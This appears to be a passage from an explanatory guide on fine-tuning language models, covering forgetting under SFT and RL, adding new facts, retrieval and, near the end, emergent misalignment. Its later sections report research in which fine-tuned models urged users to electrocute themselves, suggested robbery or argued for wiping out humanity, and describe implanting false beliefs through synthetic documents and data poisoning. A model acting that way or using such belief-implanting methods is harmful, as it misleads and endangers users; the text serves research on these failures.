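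The result held less reliably with Adam, the usual optimiser, unless the learning rate was small. A language model also has no single score for each fact, so no constant can undo its forgetting this way. But something similar does happen in language models. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Junhao Zheng and colleagues taught a model facts about one group of invented people and then about another. Accuracy on the first group collapsed early in the second round. When they retrained the model on half of the first group, it also recovered most of the facts about the other half, which weren't in the retraining data. The model must have kept those facts but lost the habit of answering that type of question. The researchers called this *spurious forgetting*.

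Even when fine-tuning lowers scores consistently across models, they may not have lost knowledge. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes 12 models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, all of which scored about 3 points lower on common-sense questions because of how the test obtained their answers. A hospital whose tuned model fails on drug doses should therefore try a different prompt, with a few worked examples, before retraining the model on the doses.

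### KL divergence and RL's Razor

None of this predicts which training run will cause forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a simple rule. They claim that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers from the original model's, measured only on the new task. Their measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

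π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, and π(y) is the tuned model's. The sum runs over all possible answers, and the result is averaged over the new task's prompts. KL is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the tuned model makes an answer that used to be common very rare.

Here is an invented example with one prompt and three possible answers, two of them correct.

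| Answer | Original model | Tuned on its own correct answers | Tuned on a teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 50% | 61.25% | 1% |
| B (correct) | 30% | 36.75% | 97% |
| C (wrong) | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 0.30 | 2.06 |

Both tuned models are right 98% of the time. But the teacher happened to prefer answer B, so imitating it moved the model about seven times as far as the other tuning did. If the claim is right, the model that imitated the teacher will forget more.

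Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, some with SFT and others with RL. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, RL left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

To test the cause, they built a much smaller experiment in which a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many right answers, as in language. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured forgetting as the loss of that skill. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The distance the weights moved explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured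 it. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

They also worked out which correct labels would keep KL as low as possible and used those for SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than the RL model, so SFT can match or beat RL at limiting forgetting when it has the right training data.

### Why on-policy data keeps KL small

RL differs from SFT mainly in that it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data) and makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately and found that on-policy data explained why RL causes less forgetting. RL that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from other models caused about as much as SFT.

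In its simplest form, RL samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. This raises the correct answers in proportion to how likely they already were, as in the middle column of the example. No other way of being always right stays closer to the original model. For any set of probabilities q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ filtered π₀) − ln(original chance of a correct answer)

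The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the original model with its wrong answers filtered out. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated RL steps lead to the closest solution, but the proof relies on assumptions that they say neural networks don't generally meet. It also uses KL with the two models swapped, which explained 93% of forgetting in the digit experiment, compared with 96% for KL in the other direction.

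SFT has no such preference for nearby solutions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one, like the mixture of writers described earlier. If SFT uses only examples of the new behaviour, any probability left on the old one counts as error, so training drives the old behaviour's weight towards zero. This is an extreme case, because a real model can learn to use the new behaviour only for prompts that call for it.

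Chen, Razin and colleagues independently found the same difference between SFT and RL in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). The answers they used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the trained task and "loss" is the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss means the other tasks improved.

| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
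|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

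Developers often penalize high KL during RL. Removing the penalty made little difference in most of these tests, so it wasn't what protected the models. SFT on answers the model wrote before training still caused a lot of forgetting, but there was little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers it didn't write can even make it worse at the task. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered Qwen3-4B's score on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training the model on its own correct solutions raised the score to 94.6%.

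### Does the KL rule hold up?

Later evidence supports the advice to use on-policy data more strongly than it supports the claim that KL reliably predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that KL didn't always predict it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the rule on Qwen and Llama models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation came from only six runs, so this is weak evidence against the rule. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that SFT damaged a 3-billion-parameter model's existing circuits more than RL did, and suggests that this damage explains some of the forgetting that KL doesn't predict.

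The theory also has a gap. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds how far performance on an old task can fall, using the KL on that task. For a reward of 0 or 1, accuracy can fall by at most √(KL/2), so if the KL over whole answers is 0.02, accuracy falls by no more than 10 points. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task, which is much easier because nobody can list everything a model already knows. But no theorem guarantees that a model that has changed little on discharge letters has also changed little on chemistry or French. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

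The gap between SFT and RL may also be smaller than the early experiments suggested. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, on which the model scored 41.2% before fine-tuning. With one learning rate and batch size, SFT raised this score to 67.4% but lowered the average on older tasks from 65.0% to 54.3%. With one-fifth the learning rate and one-quarter the batch size, the model scored 66.3% on the science questions and 63.5% on the older tasks. This fits the finding by Rofin and colleagues that lower learning rates preserve more general ability. It is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*, which searched over similar settings and still found a steep trade-off.

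### Larger models

Larger models don't reliably forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT experiment on chemistry questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with higher scores but faced the same trade-off. Harmon and colleagues found somewhat less forgetting in larger models. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, and smaller models clearly forgot more in only a few areas, such as citing sources.

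The match between teacher and student may matter more. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from Qwen3-32B to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Gemma forgot across a much wider range of tasks. The Qwen student beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside its training. A teacher from the same family probably produces answers to which the student already assigns high probability, which makes them closer to on-policy data. The comparison is confounded because the Qwen model was a base model and Gemma had already been through post-training. These models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear whether the KL rule holds at that scale.

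RL doesn't prevent all forgetting, either. In *CFA* (2026), RL on four text-only models changed average scores on other tasks by less than a point, but the score on one benchmark fell by 7.2%. Models that also process images forgot much more.

A model can forget what it learned earlier in the same RL run. Once it solves a problem on every attempt, that problem no longer provides a training signal, but updates from other problems keep changing the weights. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting models, either in their original order or shuffled. For Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics, training on the same answers gave a pass@64 of 51.9% in the original order and 59.4% in shuffled order. Keeping the original order but mixing earlier successes back in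 recovered 7.2 points of the 7.5-point gap. This forgetting may partly explain why RL-trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts.

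## Can fine-tuning add facts the base model never learned?

Fine-tuning can add new facts to a model, but adding each fact takes far more text than changing the model's behaviour. In a set of two thousand discharge letters, every letter shows the house style, but perhaps only three mention that the hospital's pharmacy caps a certain drug at 40 milligrams a day. Researchers call it *knowledge injection* when they train a model on facts it didn't know so that it can recall and use them.

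Experiments on knowledge injection need facts that weren't in the model's pretraining data, so many researchers invent them. *AutoDataBench* (2026) instead tests a 13-billion-parameter model, pretrained only on text from before 1931, on 1,000 real facts from the 1930s to the 2020s. Researchers can also run a simpler check by asking the test questions before fine-tuning. The base models in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) got only 4% to 6% right, and larger models did no better than smaller ones, so nearly all of their later correct answers must have come from fine-tuning.

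### Memorising a text without learning its facts

A model can learn to recite a document perfectly and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small transformers from scratch on all these biographies and no other text. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

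| Biographies in the training data | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| Five wordings per person, same order | 41% |
| One wording per person, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings per person, each in a random order | 96.6% |

More training didn't help. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes through the single biographies.

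To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could name the employer only 2% of the time just after the person's name, but about 100% of the time just before the employer appeared. So the model had learned to associate the employer with the preceding birth date, university and degree. That is enough to recite the biography, but answering a question requires recalling the employer from the name alone. The model still answered 33% of birth date questions correctly, because birth dates came directly after the name. When the order of the facts varied, the model had to connect each fact to the name, and the classifier could then predict all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

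A real base model has an advantage over these small ones because its training data already describes many people in many wordings. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, the model's accuracy also rose on questions about the rest. Mixing the questions into pretraining, instead of leaving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with only one biography per person. But a hospital's letters are close to the worst case, because they tend to follow a template, with the same facts in the same order.

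### Storage capacity

A small update has more than enough capacity to store a few thousand facts. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity by training models of many sizes on facts about up to 20 million invented people. Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

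Picking one of n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits. The invented people had 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects and 263 employers. (The city of work follows from the employer, so it adds nothing.) One person's facts therefore take

log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits

or about 9 bits per fact. Five thousand such facts come to about 47,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a LoRA with 10 million trained numbers could hold 20 million bits, so the facts would fill about 0.2% of it.

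Useless text in the training data can sharply reduce capacity. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With the same reduction, the LoRA would still have room for 500,000 bits, about ten times what the 5,000 facts need. The reduction was measured in whole models trained from scratch, so applying it to a LoRA is an extrapolation, but the tenfold margin leaves plenty of room for error.

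An update can change a model's behaviour even if it is too small to store many facts. The 26-byte TinyLoRA update that raised a Qwen model's maths score holds 208 bits, which by the same arithmetic is enough for the facts about four invented people.

The main difficulty in adding a fact is the number of times the model has to see it. The figure of 2 bits per parameter assumes that each fact appears 1,000 times, but the hospital's letters mention the drug cap only three times. Training on the letters 300 times would show the model the cap 900 times, but as the biographies show, repeating the same few sentences mostly teaches the model to recite them.

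### The reversal curse

Suppose the hospital trains a model on many sentences like "Dr Imani Holt runs the Larkfield clinic". The model may learn to answer "Which clinic does Dr Holt run?" and still fail on "Who runs the Larkfield clinic?" A model trained on "A is B" often can't produce "B is A", a problem Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the *reversal curse* in 2023.

Next-token training teaches a model to predict each token from the text before it. If the training text always names Dr Holt before the Larkfield clinic, fine-tuning raises the probability of "Larkfield" after "Dr Holt" but does little to raise the probability of "Dr Holt" after "Larkfield". A model that has that text in its prompt can usually name either one when asked about the other.

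Even fifty paraphrases help only if some of them name the clinic before the doctor, as in "The director of the Larkfield clinic is Dr Holt".

### Known and unknown facts

Most fine-tuning sets contain some facts the model doesn't know, whether or not their makers intend to teach any. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how training on such facts affects the rest of a model's knowledge. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model questions about people, places and creative works, using ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, giving 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the questions into four groups.

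| Group | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples are right | 17% |
| Unknown | All 170 answers are wrong | 36% |

The model fine-tuned on a mixture of known and unknown examples fitted the known ones quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on new test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model fitted the rest.

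The damage is easiest to see in models trained on only one group. The table gives accuracy at the peak and after 50 passes.

| Training examples | All test questions, peak → 50 passes | Highly known test questions, peak → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

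After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Gekhman and colleagues count these errors as *hallucinations*, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Across all their mixtures, a simple formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

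Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half of the examples are unknown, the formula gives 36.4% when the model learns every example and 40.6% when it learns only the known half.

Either stopping training at the peak or removing the unknown examples beforehand prevented most of the harm. A hospital that only wants the model to adopt its house style can use either precaution. Neither helps if the hospital wants the model to learn the facts in those examples, because both keep the model from learning them.

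The experiment also taught each fact poorly, as one question and answer repeated in the same wording up to 50 times. So it is good evidence about fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, but weaker evidence about training on varied documents.

### How a model learns facts, and why new ones damage old ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the whole learning process in a small model with 44 million parameters, again using invented biographies. The model learned in three phases. It first picked up general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the level achievable from those statistics alone, without facts about any individual. Finally, it began to learn who was born where.

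The length of the flat phase grew nearly in proportion to the number of people. During this phase, the model built the attention circuits that look up a fact from a name. When a new model used the attention patterns of one that had already finished this phase, the flat phase disappeared. Real base models already have such circuits, so fine-tuning doesn't need to build them again.

As soon as the model could recall facts about people in its training data, it also started giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in that data. Fine-tuning it on new people then made it forget much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, while it learned almost nothing about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover later, but didn't prevent the initial forgetting.

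This seems to conflict with the PaLM 2-S results, where the damage came only later in training. The difference is probably due to the data. The small model was pretrained only on biographies, and its fine-tuning set contained only people who weren't in them. PaLM 2-S had learned from much broader data, and most of its fine-tuning mixtures included facts it had already learned.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares three possible causes of these hallucinations. Training on unknown facts may teach a model to answer whether or not it knows, the model may run out of capacity, or new facts may interfere with similar old ones. To test these explanations, the team taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such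 as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

The model learned all the new facts in both cases, even when there were a million. But with a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points, while with random codes it never fell by more than 4. If the cause were limited capacity or learning to guess, accuracy should have fallen about equally in both cases. The team also tested names between realistic and random, using 10,000 facts each time. The similarity column shows how closely the base model's internal activity for the invented names matched its activity for real cities before any training.

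| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that connects a vector k for each place to an answer. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also changes its answer about Milan:

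rise in the score of "Greece" for Milan ∝ learning rate × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

The dot product is large when the model represents the two places in similar ways. The kernel view of fine-tuning has the same structure. Overlap helps when similar examples should get the same answer, as with two favourable film reviews. With facts, similar examples need different answers, so overlap spreads errors between them. This is the best available explanation of why behaviour is easier to teach than facts.

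The experiment doesn't fully rule out the guessing theory. It measured only whether the model still answered questions it used to get right. Training on unknown facts could also make a model less willing to say "I don't know", and the experiment wouldn't detect that change.

If interference is the cause, a model should be able to learn new facts without it. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model when its answer probabilities moved away from those of a frozen copy trained for one pass on known facts only. In a test with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points. With the penalty, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights themselves didn't work, which fits the evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting better than distance in weights does. *MixSD*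 (2026) proposes a related method that teaches each fact in wording to which the model assigns high probability.

Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Zucchet and colleagues likewise found that attention patterns stayed stable while old facts disappeared. They concluded that the damage was in the *feed-forward* layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual memory.

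### Rewriting a small corpus into a large one

A developer who needs hundreds of varied appearances of each fact can have a language model write them. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this for 265 articles and short books, a total of 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists the people, places and concepts in it.
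2. For pairs and triples from the list, the model writes a new text about how they relate to each other, with the original document in its prompt.

"Synthetic Continued Pretraining" lists the entities in each document and has a language model write about how pairs and triples of them relate. A list of 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a small collection can produce much more text. The paper's collection grew to 455 million tokens, 350 times its original size.

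They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the new texts and asked it four-option questions about the documents, without showing it the documents. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse, and training on simple paraphrases improved it much more slowly. Some of GPT-4's own knowledge might have leaked into the new texts, which it wrote, but that can't account for the whole result, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the same questions without the documents.

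EntiGraph adds no information beyond what is in the documents. A drug manual might state on one page that a drug belongs to a certain class, and on another that drugs in this class require kidney tests. Training on the manual teaches these two facts separately. A synthetic text about the drug and kidney tests states that the drug requires them, so the model can learn this conclusion directly. The method also presents facts in both directions, which should reduce the reversal curse.

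In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let a model choose how to rewrite each document. They asked it to propose ways of studying the document, such as drawing up a timeline or inventing an analogy, and then to carry them out. They compared Active Reading with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 4 billion words of generated text for each method. They tested the results with two sets of questions, one on obscure facts from Wikipedia and the other on company filings.

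| Training | Wikipedia questions | Questions on company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, without knowing the type of test | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, knowing the type of test | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, but with the correct document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

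Paraphrasing stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to paraphrase a document.

Learning a larger collection is harder. When the team added 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, the model recalled far fewer of the facts in the original ones. They recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in much more general pretraining text. Adding facts in bulk requires large changes to the weights, and the general text repairs the damage those changes cause. For changing behaviour, the advice is instead to use a low learning rate, which protects what the model already knows.

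The rewriting method may matter less than the amount and variety of text it produces. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only seven fixed prompts, such as requests for a mind map, a case study, or a discussion between two readers. At large scale, this matched or beat EntiGraph and Active Reading. On questions about 200 Wikipedia passages, a Qwen model scored 58.2% after training on five rewrites of each passage and 70.7% after training on 27. The team also found that generators trained with RL to write better study material had an early advantage, but it faded as the amount of text grew because their text was less varied.

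A hospital with two thousand letters of 500 tokens each has about a million tokens. Expanding them by the same factor as Yang and colleagues did would mean generating and training on 350 million tokens. Many organisations could afford that, but the dataset would no longer be small. Low loss on the letters wouldn't show that the model had learned the facts in them. Training a finished assistant on so many plain documents can also weaken its assistant behaviour. Yang and colleagues avoided this by starting from a base model and teaching it to follow instructions afterwards.

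Restoring a whole field is a much bigger job. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, implies that a modest amount of fine-tuning won't easily put back a field that a developer removed from the pretraining data.

### How firmly does a model hold a new fact?

A model may repeat a new fact when asked about it but fail to use it in other contexts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this by teaching models false claims, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. It used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and papers from an imagined world where the claim is true. The developer then trains a LoRA on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document keep the model from bringing up the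 claim in unrelated conversations.

The team taught Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 24 false claims, one at a time, and tested each in several ways. To check whether the model used a claim indirectly, they asked it, for example, to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning baking temperatures. To put the model under pressure, they told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or they had Claude argue against the claim over four turns.

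Claims taught through synthetic documents mostly held up in both the indirect tests and the tests under pressure. A prompt asserting the claim worked nearly as well in the indirect tests, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Editing the weights directly, one association at a time, did poorly throughout. Letting a model reason for longer made no consistent difference. In tests on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning rarely led it to reject an implanted claim.

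The result depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. The team also trained classifiers to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements using the model's internal activity. These caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even a successful classifier doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as false, because it may be detecting quirks of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than normal web pages.

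*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a variant that falls between prompting and full training. Its training documents follow a system prompt that states the fact, so that a similar prompt can switch the belief on later. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs gave way when a user kept pushing back. The comparison with the standard method isn't quite fair, since the variant had 200 to 500 documents per fact and the standard method had 10,000.

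These results point to a risk in rewriting a domain corpus, because the method does not distinguish true claims from plausible false ones. If the hospital's documents contain a believable but wrong dose, rewriting them will produce hundreds of texts that repeat the error, and the trained model may keep stating the wrong dose even when a doctor objects. The hospital therefore needs to check the facts in its documents before rewriting them.

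### Retrieval

The main alternative is to keep the facts outside the model. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search system finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The weights don't change, so adding a fact this way can't damage the facts the model has already learned.

At its best, training comes close to retrieval on simple recall. In the Active Reading experiments, the trained model scored 66.3% on the Wikipedia questions, and an untrained copy with the correct document in its prompt scored 65.9%. On company filings, where many questions require calculation or reasoning, the trained model scored 26.8% and the untrained copy with the document scored 44.4%. These comparisons assume that the search always finds the correct document, but a real search sometimes returns the wrong passage.

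They also use only an 8-billion-parameter model, which understates what retrieval can do. With the correct document in its prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 90.6% on the Wikipedia questions and 57.4% on the filings. Much of the smaller model's trouble was therefore in reading the document, which an organisation can fix by switching to a better model. Facts trained into the old model's weights don't carry over, so the organisation would have to train the new model on them again.

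Training and retrieval can also work together. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a search system that found the right article 99.6% of the time. The model scored 56.2% with EntiGraph training alone, 60.4% with search alone, and 62.6% with both. Training on 455 million tokens therefore added only about 2 points to search, though the gain might be larger where search works less well.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that SFT on questions and answers may teach the test's format, or shortcuts to the answer, along with the facts. A fair comparison between fine-tuning and retrieval would give the retrieval model the same practice with the format.

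For facts that change or may need checking, retrieval has practical advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. When the pharmacy lowers its cap from 40 milligrams to 30, the hospital can edit one document, and the doctor can see which document the answer came from. A model that learned the old cap from hundreds of synthetic texts would need hundreds more to learn the new one, and might still sometimes give the old one. Training makes more sense for stable background knowledge that bears on many questions, such as how the drugs in a specialty relate to each other, because a search for a few passages can easily miss part of it. The hospital could sensibly fine-tune on its letters for style, stop before the model starts memorising their details, and have the model retrieve doses from a database each time.

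## Why does narrow training data change behaviour on other subjects?

Training a model on new facts about invented places can damage its memory of real places that it represents in a similar way. Training on flawed answers can change its behaviour on subjects much further from the training data. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. The team used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow flawed data.

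An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. It differs from a model with weakened refusals, which helps users who ask for something harmful.

### Insecure code

The training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a vulnerability that the user hadn't asked for. Another model then scored the trained model's answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to 48 questions registered in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

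*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the two most important controls. Training on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code when the request explained that the code was for teaching. The teaching version had nearly the same answers as the original and differed mainly in the apparent reason for writing insecure code, so the vulnerabilities alone can't be the cause of the broad misalignment.

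*Nature* published the work in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was also affected, and it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to others.

### Bad medical, financial and sports advice

Many organisations fine-tune models on advice, while few would use deliberately insecure code. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on three sets of harmful advice, about medicine, risky investments and extreme sports. Even models with 0.5 billion parameters began giving misaligned answers on other subjects. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. Training a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix was enough to cause the effect.

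*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended this to eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions per domain, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer, then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets. In every domain, training on wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

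Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This makes skimming a poor way to check a dataset, because the subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and looked more plausible. The difference may come partly from the scoring, though, because obviously wrong training data made models give more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

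Erasing a model's safety training can't be the main way fine-tuning causes misalignment. The OpenAI team repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and that version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

### How much flawed data it takes, and how little good data reverses it

Most real datasets are only partly wrong, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500) were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared when 75% were wrong. A hospital's discharge letters, if they contain only occasional mistakes, are probably well below either level.

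These figures aren't safe limits, however, because they come from one model and one set of test questions, and the team warns that deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller shares of bad data. When only 5% of the data was bad, an internal feature linked to misaligned behaviour was already more active, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Fine-tuning on good data quickly reversed the effect. The team took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it again on secure ones, in batches of four. After 35 steps, its misalignment score was 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

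A low score doesn't mean the model has returned to its original state. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully disappeared after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) review later work in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and point out that some remedies only hide the problem. The treated models pass standard tests but misbehave when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data.

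### Weird generalization

Training data can change a model's behaviour on other subjects even when the data is harmless and correct. In December 2025, several of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment reported a wider pattern, which they called *weird generalization*. In one experiment, they trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. Marks and colleagues give the example of an answer that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

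In another experiment, the team trained a model on 90 facts about a person's life and tastes. Each fact was harmless and could have described many people, so a filter that checked the examples one at a time would have removed none of them. Together, however, the facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to answer as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

Domain data often has this kind of hidden pattern. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on letters from the 1990s, the old drug names and phrasing could in principle push it towards 1990s medicine on subjects the letters never mention. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a large set of letters would contain many other signals. Still, the bird names show that training on old text can change much more than a model's vocabulary.

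### Selecting a persona

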